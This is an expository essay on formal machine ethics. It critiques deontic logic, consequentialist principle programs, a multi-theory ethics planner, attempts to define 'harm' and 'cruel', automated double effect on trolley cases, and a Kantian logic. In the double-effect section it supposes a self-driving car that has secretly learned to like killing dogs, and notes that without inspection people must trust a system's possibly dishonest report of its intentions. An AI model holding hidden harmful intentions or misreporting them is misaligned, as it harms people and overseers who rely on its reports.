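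Conditional obligation can express part of the advice, as it did for gentle murder. With f for "you use five bullets" and s for "you use six", O(f|f ∨ s) doesn't imply that you may use five when you could refuse to play. But once you can't refuse, using five becomes an ordinary duty, and the formula doesn't express that using five is wrongful.

### "Least bad" in a program

*A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) presents a program that applies several moral principles to the same decision. Separate parts work out what happens, what causes what, which consequences are good and which acts are permitted. A user can therefore change the account of what is good without rewriting the rest.

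Their test case is a doctor who can give one of three experimental treatments to 100 patients. Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. The other patients stay as they were. Each cure counts as +1 and each death as −1, so the totals are −5, +5 and +20. The five consequentialist principles give these results:

| Principle | A treatment is forbidden if | Permitted |
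|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful acts | it has bad consequences and no good ones | All three |
| Least bad consequence | its worst consequence is worse than another treatment's worst consequence | Alpha |
| Benefits against costs | it does more harm than good | Beta and Gamma |
| Act utilitarianism | another treatment has a better total | Gamma |
| Rule utilitarianism | it falls under a rule that does more harm than good overall | All three |

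The principle of the least bad consequence permits only Alpha, the one treatment that kills more people than it cures. Gamma has the best total, but 30 of its cures depend on organs from the patients it kills. None of these five principles forbids a treatment for that reason, though the doctrine of double effect would.

Berreby and colleagues describe "least bad" as a principle for decisions under uncertainty, where you assume that each option will have its worst consequence. But nothing is uncertain in their test, because the cures and the deaths all happen. The program picks Alpha because it treats all the deaths from a treatment as one event, and 20 deaths are less bad than 25 or 30. If the programmer had entered each death as a separate event, the worst consequence of every treatment would be a single death, and the principle would permit all three.

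The same would happen with the flood. If the programmer entered each farmer's loss as a separate consequence, "least bad" would choose B, which has the smallest individual loss. If she entered the flood as one event with one total, it would choose C. The principle is therefore not fully defined until someone decides what counts as one consequence.

The results also depend on the account of what is good. When Berreby and colleagues replaced helpfulness with respect for the right to life, the choice under act utilitarianism changed from Gamma to Alpha. In this version, any event that involves people and doesn't violate the right counts as good, so patients whom a treatment leaves unchanged add to its score, and a treatment that did nothing for anyone would score 100. The totals are 60 for Alpha, 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma.

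*Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (Limarga, Song and colleagues, 2024) compares five other formal principles by testing which of 15 general properties each has. One property is that the principle permits at least one plan whenever any are available. The paper's version of utilitarianism has this property, since some plan has the highest score even when all of them are terrible. A principle that permits only plans that improve on the starting point lacks it, and so do three principles about avoiding harm.

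Their example is a robot in a burning building. Employees will be injured unless it evacuates them immediately, and the building will suffer more damage unless it puts out the fire immediately. The principle of harm avoidance forbids a plan that leads to any harm, unless every available plan leads to that harm. The robot could avoid the injuries by evacuating people first or avoid the damage by fighting the fire first, but no plan avoids both. So when both count as harms, the principle forbids every plan. Ada's problem has the same structure, since she can fulfil either of her duties but not both.

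Another of the 15 properties is that a permitted plan stays permitted when other plans become unavailable. All five principles have this property, but the regret rule doesn't. It recommends barley to the farmer only when mushrooms are also an option.

### A planner for several moral theories

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that can use several moral theories at once when outcomes are uncertain. The planner adapts a procedure by Sven Ove Hansson, in which you imagine looking back on your decision from each possible outcome. Suppose a company can make a beauty product or do research that has a 50% chance of producing a life-saving drug. If it makes the beauty product, people can later criticize it for missing the chance to save lives. If it does the research and fails, they can't criticize it, because the risk was worth taking at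 the time. The regret rule compares only how things turn out, so it ignores this difference.

The planner works roughly like this:

1. It lists the possible outcomes of each policy, with their probabilities.
2. A moral theory objects to an outcome if another policy could have led to a better one and also had better prospects at the start, both by that theory's standard.
3. A policy's "non-acceptability" is the total probability of the outcomes that a theory objects to, added up over all the theories.
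4. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest score, which is ideally 0.

Kolker and colleagues apply this to Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In a simple version, he has an 84% chance of dying if he waits for a delivery. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that both survive, 15% that only Hal dies, 15% that only Carla dies and 10% that both die. One theory counts deaths, another forbids stealing, and neither has priority.

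Waiting scores 0.84 because it is open to objection under the first theory whenever Hal dies. Stealing scores 1 because it is open to objection under the second theory whatever happens. Waiting has the lower score, so Hal should wait, even though waiting leads to 0.84 deaths on average and stealing to 0.5. Read literally, the printed formula gives stealing a score of 3, because it counts a separate objection from each of the three possible outcomes of waiting. The score would then depend on how finely someone had divided those outcomes.

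The main tests use a longer version, in which the delivery is 200 minutes away and Hal may get caught or leave money for Carla. These are some of the results:

| Theories | Chosen policy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare above Hal's | Stay at home | 0 |
| Hal's welfare above Carla's | Steal | 0 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's and a ban on stealing, ranked equally | Steal | 0.237 |
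| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation, both above Carla's welfare | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

Kolker and colleagues connect the fall from 0.237 to 0.147 with the compensation. But in the last test Carla's welfare also ranks below the other considerations, and in the simpler tests that ranking alone reduced the score from 0.109 to 0. The tests therefore don't show how much of the improvement comes from paying her.

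Each test took less than 60 milliseconds on a laptop, but the problem has only 286 combinations of situation and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the time and memory needed to grow exponentially, and recommend the planner for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

Unlike the principle of harm avoidance, the planner still recommends a policy when every policy is open to objection, and a score above 0 indicates a dilemma. However, someone can still be seriously harmed under a policy that scores 0. When Carla's welfare ranks above Hal's, Hal stays at home and almost certainly dies, but this policy scores 0 because the ranking overrides every objection on his behalf.

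## Evaluative words that resist definition

The planner that advised Hal the diabetic could rank his welfare above Carla's, but it couldn't work out what welfare is. The robot in the burning building avoided harm only because someone had already listed which outcomes were harms. Deontic logic leaves this work to its users. Take the rule "Do not be cruel", with C(x) for "x is cruel" and F(x) for "x is forbidden":

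1. C(x) → F(x), for every act x (premise)
2. C(k), where k stands for "kicking the dog" (premise)
3. F(k) (from 1 and 2)

A machine can check this derivation, but the derivation would also pass if C stood for "courteous". If the rule were "Do not park here after six", you could settle the second premise by looking at a clock, but there is no such test for "cruel".

Philosophers call "cruel" a thick term because it describes as well as evaluates. Words like "good" and "wrong" are called thin because they evaluate but describe very little. Philosophers have argued that neither kind can be defined in neutral words, even though thick terms have some descriptive content to start from.

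### Moore's open question

The British philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that nobody can define "good". Here is his argument applied to the suggestion that "good" means "pleasant":

1. If "good" means "pleasant", then to ask whether pleasure is good is to ask whether pleasure is pleasant.
2. Nobody who understands the words can wonder whether pleasure is pleasant, but people can wonder whether it is good.
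3. So "good" doesn't mean "pleasant". (from 1 and 2)
4. The same argument works against every other definition of "good" in neutral terms.
5. So "good" has no such definition. (from 3 and 4)

In the chapter *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore applies the argument to a more sophisticated definition, that the good is what we desire to desire. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes could then say that cigarettes aren't good. But we can ask whether it is good to desire to desire something. Under this definition, that question means "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire it?", and Moore points out that nobody who asks it has anything so complicated in mind.

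Moore's own theory was vulnerable too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005), he defined "one ought to do x" as "x will produce the most good possible". Bertrand Russell replied that "you ought to do what will produce the most good" means more than "what will produce the most good will produce the most good", and Moore soon gave up the definition. The same objection applies to defining "obligatory" as "true in the best worlds".

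The encyclopedia's entry gives several objections to Moore. In step 4, he generalizes from a few failed definitions, though the next one might succeed. In step 2, he assumes that a correct definition must look trivial to anyone who understands the word, but then no definition could teach us anything about a concept we already use. Moore's defenders answer that a correct definition comes to look trivial once we accept it, and that this never happens with "good".

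Another objection is that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same property. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, even though "water" doesn't mean "H₂O". Derek Parfit replied that the concept of water has a gap for chemists to fill, because water is whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers. He thought the concept of goodness has no such gap.

An explication doesn't have to preserve the old word's meaning, so someone building a language can accept Moore's conclusion and still define "good" as "pleasant". But the language would then no longer be neutral between moral views. Someone who thinks a torturer's pleasure isn't good could express this only as "this pleasure isn't pleasant", which is a contradiction.

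### Do cruel acts have anything in common?

Kicking a dog can be cruel, and so can teasing a sensitive person or forgetting to invite someone to a party. A spinal tap causes pain without being cruel. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes these examples from Margaret Little, who claimed that we can't say what cruel acts share without using the concept of cruelty. Philosophers call words like this "shapeless". Simon Kirchin gives the example of refusing to share chocolate with a child who badly wants it. Refusing may be cruel, but it may be kind if her teeth are at risk, and sharing may be kinder after all if somebody has just hurt her feelings.

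The idea comes from a 1981 paper by John McDowell. He accepted that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some other way. But he thought this was compatible with the following argument:

1. However many cruel acts we list in neutral terms, there may be no neutral way to group just those acts together.
2. If there is none, someone who knows only the neutral descriptions can't reliably pick out new cases.
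3. So we may need to understand "cruel" already to see why the acts belong together. (from 1 and 2)

McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, use the comparison of tin openers, which are all physical objects, though physics has no category for them.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reject shapelessness. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, they begin with how descriptive information changes our moral judgements. We hear that someone broke a promise and think she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she did it to save a life and think she acted rightly, until we learn that many more people died as a result. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reports their main argument, which runs roughly like this:

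1. We learn a word from a limited number of examples.
2. We can then apply it correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that we have latched on to something that the cases have in common.
4. So the cases have something in common, however complex it may be. (from 1, 2 and 3)

The things a word applies to may have in common only that each has at least one of several features. If some games are competitive, some need skill and the rest are amusing, then all games share the feature of being competitive, skilful or amusing. Jackson, Pettit and Smith add that words apply to things because of what the things are like. If right acts were a jumble, it would be incredible that we apply one word to them so consistently.

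Tsu doubts step 3. In experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, people took longer to identify penguins as birds than to identify robins as birds. This suggests that they had learned what typical birds are like, rather than a feature that all birds share. John Horty's work on default rules suggests that knowing the word "bird" involves knowing that birds fly unless something prevents it. Tsu also points out that people consistently apply "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which have different structures and chemical compositions.

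The example of jade shows that whether a pattern is adequate depends on its purpose. Tsu thinks "jadeite or nephrite" is too trivial to count as a shared feature, but an equally short and accurate definition of "cruel" would be very useful to anyone building a formal language. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue only that a pattern exists, and a pattern that people can follow but nobody can write down is no use as a definition.

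Väyrynen doubts that only evaluative words resist definition. We probably can't say what all painful things have in common without using the concept of pain, and philosophers have struggled to define even "horse" and "red". He seems to be right, but the comparison is only partly reassuring, because people often disagree about which acts are cruel. They hardly ever disagree about which animals are horses, so a stable can keep exact records of its horses without a definition.

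### Cases that nobody thought of

Even a word that has worked well so far may fail in a new case. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility "open texture". Learning the word "alive" from dogs and trees doesn't teach people whether viruses are alive. Likewise, someone who learned "harm" from broken bones and ruined crops may not know whether a person who secretly reads your diary harms you. An exact definition has to settle such cases, and may settle them arbitrarily.

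A more ambitious claim is that ethics as a whole is indefinable, meaning that no moral theory can be simple, precise and free of arbitrary distinctions while also giving acceptable answers to every dilemma. The argument is as follows:

1. Our moral intuitions evolved under many different pressures, to help people cooperate in the conditions our ancestors lived in.
2. So we have no reason to expect principles based on them to agree in very unfamiliar cases.
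3. We now face such cases, for example when we ask how many people there should be in the future.
4. So any precise theory will probably either conflict with some strong intuition or draw an arbitrary line. (from 2 and 3)

It seems that adding people with happy lives can't make the world worse, and that making people more equal can't either. But repeating these two steps can take us from a small population with wonderful lives to an enormous one with lives barely worth living, which seems much worse. If the argument is right, the best theory might be incomplete or vague. For example, it might hold that welfare matters while rejecting every precise definition of welfare.

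The appeal to evolution isn't enough by itself. Our sense of number presumably evolved for small quantities too, yet arithmetic works for enormous ones. The population example is stronger because the conflict follows from the principles themselves. But a formal language can also help here, since people can use it to write the principles down and prove that they conflict.

One could reply that the right theory is the one we would accept if we were better informed and had reflected for long enough. But there are many ways to idealize a person, and they may lead to different theories.

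The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* reports Aristotle's warning against seeking too much exactness in ethics and his view that moral generalizations hold only "for the most part". Default rules can express the second point, but a rule such as "cruel acts are forbidden unless there is an exception" still leaves "cruel" undefined.

### Norms as the result of moral reasoning

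Starting from general rules may be a mistake. The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought that wise people examine a serious moral problem in detail, and only afterwards turn their answer into a reusable principle. Atkinson and Bench-Capon model this process in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, treating norms as an output of moral reasoning rather than an input.

They use the story of Hal, who has lost his insulin and could take Carla's. Each argument for or against an action appeals to a value that the action would promote or damage, either life or freedom. If two arguments conflict, a ranking of the values determines which one wins. When Hal ranks life above freedom and gives his own interests the same weight as Carla's, the results are:

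| Who has money? | Should Hal take the insulin? | Should he compensate Carla? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | He can't |
| Only Carla | Yes | He can't |
| Only Hal | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Either choice is acceptable |

Hal doesn't know whether Carla has money, so these verdicts are too specific to guide him. Atkinson and Bench-Capon therefore derive more general principles. If Hal has money, he should take the insulin and compensate Carla. If he has none, he may take it or not. Taking it is at least excusable, because he can't tell whether he is endangering her life or only costing her money.

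This reasoning used no rule about theft, but it did depend on evaluative words. Someone had to rank life above freedom and decide what would count as a loss of freedom. In the model, Hal and Carla lose freedom exactly when they run out of money. A later simulation needed three levels of money because, with only two, compensating Carla would have made no difference when she already had some. These choices are reasonable for a small model, but its definition of freedom is the kind Moore attacked, since we can still ask whether a rich prisoner is free.

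### Trying to define harm

"Harm" looks easier to define than "cruel" or "free", because it seems to require only a comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise:

*An act harms a person if and only if she is worse off than she would have been without it.*

If w(x) measures how well off a person is with an act and w(¬x) measures how well off she would have been without it, the act harms her when w(x) < w(¬x). The amount of harm is w(¬x) − w(x).

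Now suppose Dan opens a sluice and floods Ann's field, which ruins her crop. Eve was waiting to open the same sluice and would have done so a minute later if Dan hadn't. Ann would then have lost the same crop, so Dan's act leaves her no worse off than she would have been otherwise. According to the definition, Dan hasn't harmed her. Eve hasn't harmed her either, because Eve did nothing. Philosophers call cases like this preemption, because Dan's act prevents another that would have had the same effect.

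One repair is to hold fixed what other people actually did:

| | Does Dan open the sluice? | Does Eve open it? | Ann's crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Yes | No | Ruined |
| What would have happened without Dan's act | No | Yes | Ruined |
| The same, but with Eve's behaviour held fixed | No | No | Saved |

Under the first definition, we compare the top row with the middle one and find no difference. Under the repaired definition, an act harms a person if and only if she is worse off than she would have been without it, had everyone else behaved as they actually did. We therefore compare the top row with the bottom one, and Dan's act now counts as harming Ann.

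But suppose a bodyguard pushes her client to the ground and breaks the client's wrist, just as a gunman is about to fire. The gunman loses sight of his target and doesn't shoot. If we hold fixed that he doesn't shoot, the client would have been better off without the push, so the repaired definition counts the push as harmful even though it saved her life. We could add that an act isn't harmful if the person would really have been worse off without it. This gives the right answer about the bodyguard, but it also implies that Dan did no harm if Eve would have flooded the field a little more deeply.

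There may be a better way to fix the definition, but we would test it the same way, by asking whether it agrees with what we already think about harm. The definition also depends on the evaluative phrase "worse off". If the programmer measures this by income, the definition implies that someone who secretly reads your diary doesn't harm you. If omissions count as acts, it implies that you harm your friend whenever you could have bought her dinner and didn't.

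### Leaving the word undefined

Geometers can prove theorems about points without defining "point", because they have axioms that relate points to lines. Someone building a moral language could treat "harm" in the same way, as a primitive term constrained by axioms such as these:

- If an act harms someone, it makes her worse off in at least one respect.
- If an act harms someone who hasn't consented to it, it is forbidden unless a stronger rule allows it.

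A person then decides whether Dan has harmed Ann and enters the answer as a premise. The language derives the consequences, for instance that the act was forbidden. People who disagree about preemption can use the same language, because its axioms don't determine whether Dan harmed Ann.

This feature is also the strategy's weakness. Both axioms would be true if "harm" applied to nothing. Mally's axioms for "ought" had a similar fault, since they would be true if "ought" applied to whatever happened. The builder can rule out the most absurd interpretations by adding clear cases, such as broken legs and burned houses. But axioms and examples still leave many cases open, and the person who enters the premises has to decide those.

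### Definition by role

In the 1990s, Jackson and Pettit proposed a way to define all the moral words at once, by the part that each plays in a whole theory. The method has three steps:

1. Write down everything people accept about morality as one long theory.
2. Replace each moral word with a variable.
3. Define each word as the name of whatever property has to take the place of its variable for the theory to be true.

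Suppose the whole theory consisted of four sentences: "Breaking someone's leg harms her", "Harming people is usually wrong", "People usually resent being harmed" and "People often feel guilty about doing what they think is wrong". Call it T(harm, wrong). Replacing the moral words with variables gives T(x, y), which contains no moral words. If exactly one pair of properties makes T(x, y) true, harm is the first property in that pair and wrongness is the second.

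Harm and wrongness each help to identify the other, but the definition isn't circular. The equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 work in the same way. Neither equation alone gives the value of x or y, but together they imply that x is 7 and y is 3.

Jackson and Pettit can answer Moore that the full theory would be too long for anyone to see all its consequences at once. A question like "Is this pleasure good?" might then seem open even if the theory, and so the meaning of "good", settled it. They can also reject Parfit's claim that goodness has no gap to fill, because on their view a moral word picks out whatever plays a certain role.

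The method works only if the theory contains enough information. The equations x + y = 10 and xy = 21 imply that one number is 7 and the other is 3, but not which is which. Similarly, if two words play exactly the same role in a moral theory, that role can't distinguish them. Four sentences about harm aren't enough, since many pairs of properties would fit them.

A more serious problem is that people accept different theories. Jackson and Pettit therefore appeal to "mature folk morality", the theory people would reach after enough debate. Nobody has that theory yet, so nobody can write the definition. Debate might also lead different communities to different theories. And if ethics is indefinable, our principles may conflict. Then no properties would make all of them true, and we would have to settle for the properties that come closest to doing so.

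### Reading values from brains

June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI tries to complete the reduction in code. It is meant to give an AI system its goals, and *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* explains that human values have too many hidden parts for anyone to list them directly. The code contains no definition of harm or cruelty. It instead defines a procedure for finding out what people value, which assumes unlimited computation and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. The main steps are:

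1. For each brain, find a decision algorithm that has the same structure as the brain's causal processes. The algorithm should describe the brain's behaviour as briefly as possible and interpret it charitably, for example as coherent and rational.
2. Work out what the brain's concepts refer to, starting from sense data and building up more complex concepts through logical and causal relations.
3. Consider the ways in which the person might go on to develop, and combine the values she would have in each. Give more weight to those that better satisfy her own standards for deciding what to value.

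So if people care about harm, the procedure should reveal what they care about, including in cases of preemption, without anyone having to define harm.

Ku wrote the procedure in setlX, a programming language based on set theory. When Ku discussed the project, about 42% of the functions had automated tests. These were mostly the simpler functions, since it is hard to test code written for an infinitely powerful computer. The procedure uses Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given result), which is impossible to compute in general, so Ku suggests approximating it. Ku thinks the rest is computable in principle, but that the time needed may be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

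Like the other two strategies, this one doesn't yet tell us whether Dan harmed Ann. It is much more explicit than definition by role about how to get from physical facts to values, and other people can criticize or replace individual parts of it, but some of those parts rest on contestable choices. Different standards of charity could lead to different values for the same brain, and different weights in the third step could produce different final values. Someone could also accept that the procedure would give a certain answer and still ask whether that answer was right. Ku could reply that the procedure already includes the standards by which she would judge this, but that reply works only if the procedure has identified her standards correctly.

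Leaving "harm" undefined is the most practical choice for a language that people want to use now. The builder can still define it for a narrow purpose. An insurer, for example, could define harm as lost income, as long as nobody mistakes this for the general concept.

### A clear language with the wrong concepts

Even if someone solved all these problems and gave every moral word an exact definition, the words might still be the wrong ones to use. Two engineers could each define O clearly, one as "required to minimize total harm" and the other as "required to minimize the largest individual harm". Both do whatever O requires and blame people who don't. In the three farmers case, the first engineer would accept the formula "O(only Ann's gate is opened)" and the second would reject it.

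If the definitions fix what O means, the engineers don't contradict each other, because each says something true in her own language. But they do seem to disagree, since only one of them can have her way about the gates. The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons used a similar example, which they called Moral Twin Earth, to argue that "good" doesn't get its meaning the way "water" does. If people on another planet used "water" for a different liquid, we would say they were talking about something else. But we would say they disagreed with us if they used "good" to guide their lives and applied it to different things than we do.

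The philosopher Matti Eklund takes this further in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). He imagines a community whose words "good", "right" and "ought" guide action the way ours do but apply to different things. He asks what it could mean for our concepts, rather than theirs, to be the right ones. Asking which concepts people ought to use doesn't help, because "ought" belongs to one of the vocabularies being compared. Each community might conclude, in its own sense of "ought", that it ought to use its own concepts.

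One possible solution, which Eklund explores, is that a word's action-guiding role determines what it refers to. Any two words with the role of "ought" would then refer to the same thing, and the engineers would really disagree. At least one of them would be wrong about what O requires, even though she had defined it clearly. But it is hard to explain how a role could determine what a word refers to. If it doesn't, both engineers are right by their own definitions, and it's unclear whether there is any further fact about who has the better concept.

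Whichever answer is correct, a designed vocabulary can be clear and still fail to pick out what matters. Suppose a program awards compensation using the first definition of harm, on which Dan did not harm Ann. Ann gets nothing, even if every formula in the program is clear and every derivation is valid. She can still use the ordinary word "harm" to complain that the program uses the wrong concept. She couldn't state that complaint if the program's vocabulary were the only one she had.

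## Moral principles that a machine can check

A program that awards compensation can work with one definition of harm and a few rules. A whole principle, such as "You may cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as a means to it", takes more because it involves who acts, what she does and when, what her act causes, and what she intends by it, none of which the operator O expresses.

### Agents, times and states of mind

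The event calculus is a set of axioms in first-order logic for reasoning about times and causes. It describes the world as a series of events that start and end states. If someone throws a switch at time 3, the state "the switch is on" holds from then until another event ends it. To include people, logicians add places to their operators for the person and the time. I(a, t, p) can mean that person a intends at time t that p, and K(a, t, p) that she knows it. An obligation operator can likewise have places for who has the obligation, when, and in what situation.

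"Knows" and "intends" need their own rules, because ordinary logic lets you replace a name with any other name for the same thing. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, show what goes wrong with an example about a murder:

1. Ann knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. (premise)
2. Moe is the owner of the knife. (premise)
3. Ann knows that Moe is the killer. (from 1 and 2, by replacing "the owner of the knife")

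Ann may not know whose knife it is, so line 3 can be false when both premises are true. The language therefore has to block this replacement inside K and I.

Another useful operator is "sees to it that", which separates what people do from what merely happens. If a car changes lanes because it skids on a wet road, the driver hasn't seen to it that it changes lanes. Logicians picture the future as a tree of possible histories, and each action open to a person leaves only some of the branches possible. She sees to it that p if p is true on every branch that her action leaves possible, so neither luck nor other people can prevent it. A stricter version adds that p must be false on some branch she could have left open, so nobody sees to it that two and two make four. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, use a logic by John Horty that adds values to the branches. In this logic,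 a person ought to see to it that p if all her best actions guarantee p, and an action is among the best unless some other action is better whatever everyone else does.

### Double effect

The doctrine of double effect is an old principle about actions with both good and bad effects. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version, an action complies with it under five conditions:

1. The action isn't forbidden.
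2. The good it does exceeds the harm by more than a fixed amount.
3. The agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects aren't a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in a situation where she has to act.

They encoded the first four conditions. They left condition 5 for later work because it concerns what the agent would prefer if things were different, which is hard to compute. They also weakened condition 3 slightly. The program must be able to prove that the agent intends at least one good effect, and unable to prove that she intends a bad one.

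For condition 2, every state f has a value μ(f, y) at each time y. For every moment from the action to some horizon H, the program subtracts the total value of the states that the action ends from the total value of the states that it starts. The sum of these differences must be greater than a threshold γ. A lasting benefit counts again at every moment, so a later H makes the threshold easier to reach.

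Condition 4 needs a definition of "means". Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose testing whether a bad effect is a means to a good one by deleting from the description of the world every formula that mentions anything involved in the bad effect. If the good effect still happens, the bad one was only a side effect; otherwise, the bad effect was a means.

They tried the encoding on two of 19 cases that psychologists had used to study people's moral judgements. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for two people who can't get out of the way.

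- In the first case, the agent can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill one person.
- In the second, she can push one person in front of the trolley, which will stop it and kill him.

A death has the value −1, every other state has the value 0, and γ is 0.5. Each case description includes the premise that the agent ought to save the two people. Since she knows her situation and believes that she has this duty, the program derives that she intends to save them.

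Now apply the test for means. If you delete the person on the other track, switching the trolley still saves the two, so his death is a side effect. If you delete the person whom the agent would push, nothing stops the trolley, so his death is a means. Switching therefore complies with the doctrine and pushing doesn't. These are the times that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report:

| | Switching | Pushing |
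|---|---|---|
| Formulas that describe the case | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Check of condition 4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Does the action comply? | Yes | No |

Conditions 1 and 3 took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together.

The verdicts match what many people think, but only condition 4 rules out pushing the man. The program derives the agent's intentions from her duty to save the two people, so she intends nothing worse when she pushes him than when she throws the switch.

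The test for means is also crude, because it removes people and objects instead of effects. Suppose the agent asks a bystander to help her pull the two people off the track, and he hurts his back. The injury is a side effect. But if you delete every formula about the bystander, nobody helps and the two people die, so the test classifies his injury as a means and the rescue fails condition 4. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and present it as a first attempt.

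Checking an existing machine against the doctrine also requires access to its intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a human or a dog. The cars have the same options and assign the same values to outcomes, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Both cars hit the dog, but only the one without that intention complies with the doctrine. If nobody can inspect a system's intentions, people can only ask it what it intends and hope that its answer is honest.

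### Kant's test and the false promise

The doctrine of double effect relies on a separate list of forbidden actions. Immanuel Kant's formula of the universal law is meant to identify wrong actions without such a list. Kant applied it to maxims, which are principles of the form "I will do this for that purpose". Under the formula, you may act on a maxim only if you can will, without contradiction, that everyone should act on it.

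Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, turns this into a logic called FULL (Formula of the Universal Law Logic). Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant had in mind. On one interpretation, the action becomes inconceivable when everyone does it. On another, it conflicts with a natural purpose. Olson adopts a third, on which the action no longer achieves its purpose.

Karli wants money to travel and considers promising her friend Jan that she will repay a loan, with no intention of doing so. Her maxim has this form:

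For(Karli makes a false promise to Jan, Karli has travel money)

You get the universal law by replacing the names in the maxim with variables. "All" applies to the variables for the agent and anyone mentioned in the purpose, and "some" applies to the variables for anyone who appears only in the action. Karli's maxim becomes "Everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone."

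Olson also needs three background facts:

- B1: Someone else wills to have travel money.
- B2: Promising to repay gets you travel money only if the other person believes you.
- B3: People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

Finally, there are rules about willing. If you will something, you don't will its opposite, and you also will whatever follows from it. If you act for a purpose, your action causes that purpose. The proof supposes that Karli wills both the universal law and her own maxim:

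1. Karli wills that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise. (supposition)
2. Karli wills that someone makes a false promise. (from 1 and B1)
3. Karli wills that nobody believes promises to repay. (from 2 and B3)
4. Karli wills that promising to repay gets nobody travel money. (from 3 and B2)
5. Karli wills that her false promise to Jan doesn't get her travel money. (from 4)
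6. Karli wills to act on her maxim. (supposition)
7. Karli wills that her false promise to Jan gets her travel money. (from 6, because acting for a purpose implies causing it)
8. Karli doesn't will that her false promise fails to get her travel money. (from 7)
9. Lines 5 and 8 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

No line contains a rule against lying. Because the test applies to purposes as well as actions, it can also distinguish a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save his life from someone who cuts the patient to kill him. A plain rule against harm would need an exception for surgery.

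Olson also derives contradictions from two other maxims. The second maxim is to murder rival candidates for a job, in order to have a secure job. If everyone acted on it, someone would murder Karli, so it wouldn't give her a secure job. The third is never to help anyone, in order to have free time. If everyone acted on it, nobody would help Karli, and she couldn't stay alive, which she must do to will anything. The two kinds of contradiction correspond to Kant's two kinds of duty. There is a strict duty not to act on a maxim that defeats its own purpose, as the promise and murder maxims do. If a maxim conflicts with something that all willing requires, as never helping does, there is a looser duty to do the opposite sometimes.

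Olson's definition of obligation gives an odd result for the looser duty. It makes doing A for a purpose obligatory when omitting A for the same purpose is impermissible. It is impermissible for Karli to help no one in order to have free time, so the definition makes it obligatory for her to help someone in order to have free time, which is not what Kant meant.

The results also depend heavily on the background facts. Under B3, one false promise anywhere destroys everyone's trust. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional lies, and wants to add quantifiers for "few" and "most". The purpose in the maxim matters too. If Karli wants Jan dead out of hatred, murder still achieves this purpose when everyone who hates someone murders them. If nobody hates Karli, it is hard to see what would cause a contradiction. Redescribing the action can also remove the contradiction. Olson notes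 that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of the murder, and that a maxim with this description might pass.

The rule that you will whatever follows from what you will has a more basic problem. As printed, it applies to any material conditional that is true given the background facts. Suppose Ann doesn't return a borrowed car. Let r stand for "Ann returns the car" and M for the maxim "I will return the car in order to keep my promise".

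1. ¬r
2. M → r (because acting on a maxim includes doing the action)
3. M → ¬r (from 1, because a material conditional with a true second part is true)
4. Ann wills M. (supposition of the test)
5. Ann wills r. (from 2 and 4)
6. Ann wills ¬r. (from 3 and 4)
7. Lines 5 and 6 contradict the rule that nobody wills opposites, so M is impermissible.

So if Ann doesn't return the car, it was impermissible for her to return it, and the same goes for anything else that anyone fails to do. This is Mally's mistake again, with "wills" in place of "ought". The obvious repair is to apply the rule only to conditionals provable by logic alone, but then Karli's proof fails, because it uses the rule with B1, B2 and B3. The logic needs a way to separate the facts that Karli should carry over into the imagined world from those she should leave behind, such as what she happens to do.

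### Consistency without content

The American philosopher Harry Gensler set himself a more modest task in *Formal Ethics* (1996). He didn't try to derive particular duties. His system adds four axioms to ordinary logic, which in words amount to this:

- Act on your own moral judgements.
- Judge similar cases alike.
- Be consistent in what you believe and want.
- If you want an end, take the means it requires.

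Gensler states such axioms as bans on combinations, because the simpler versions with "if" have terrible results. For example, "If you believe you ought to do something, do it" would require someone who believes he ought to murder his neighbour to murder him. Gensler's version is closer to "Don't combine believing that you ought to do something with not doing it", which the would-be murderer can obey by giving up his belief. The difference resembles the one between p → Oq and O(p → q) in Chisholm's puzzle.

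Gensler's notation also underlines the parts of a sentence that are commands. In "If you smoke, you ought to use an ashtray", only the part about the ashtray is underlined, which shows the reader that smoking is a circumstance and not something being commanded.

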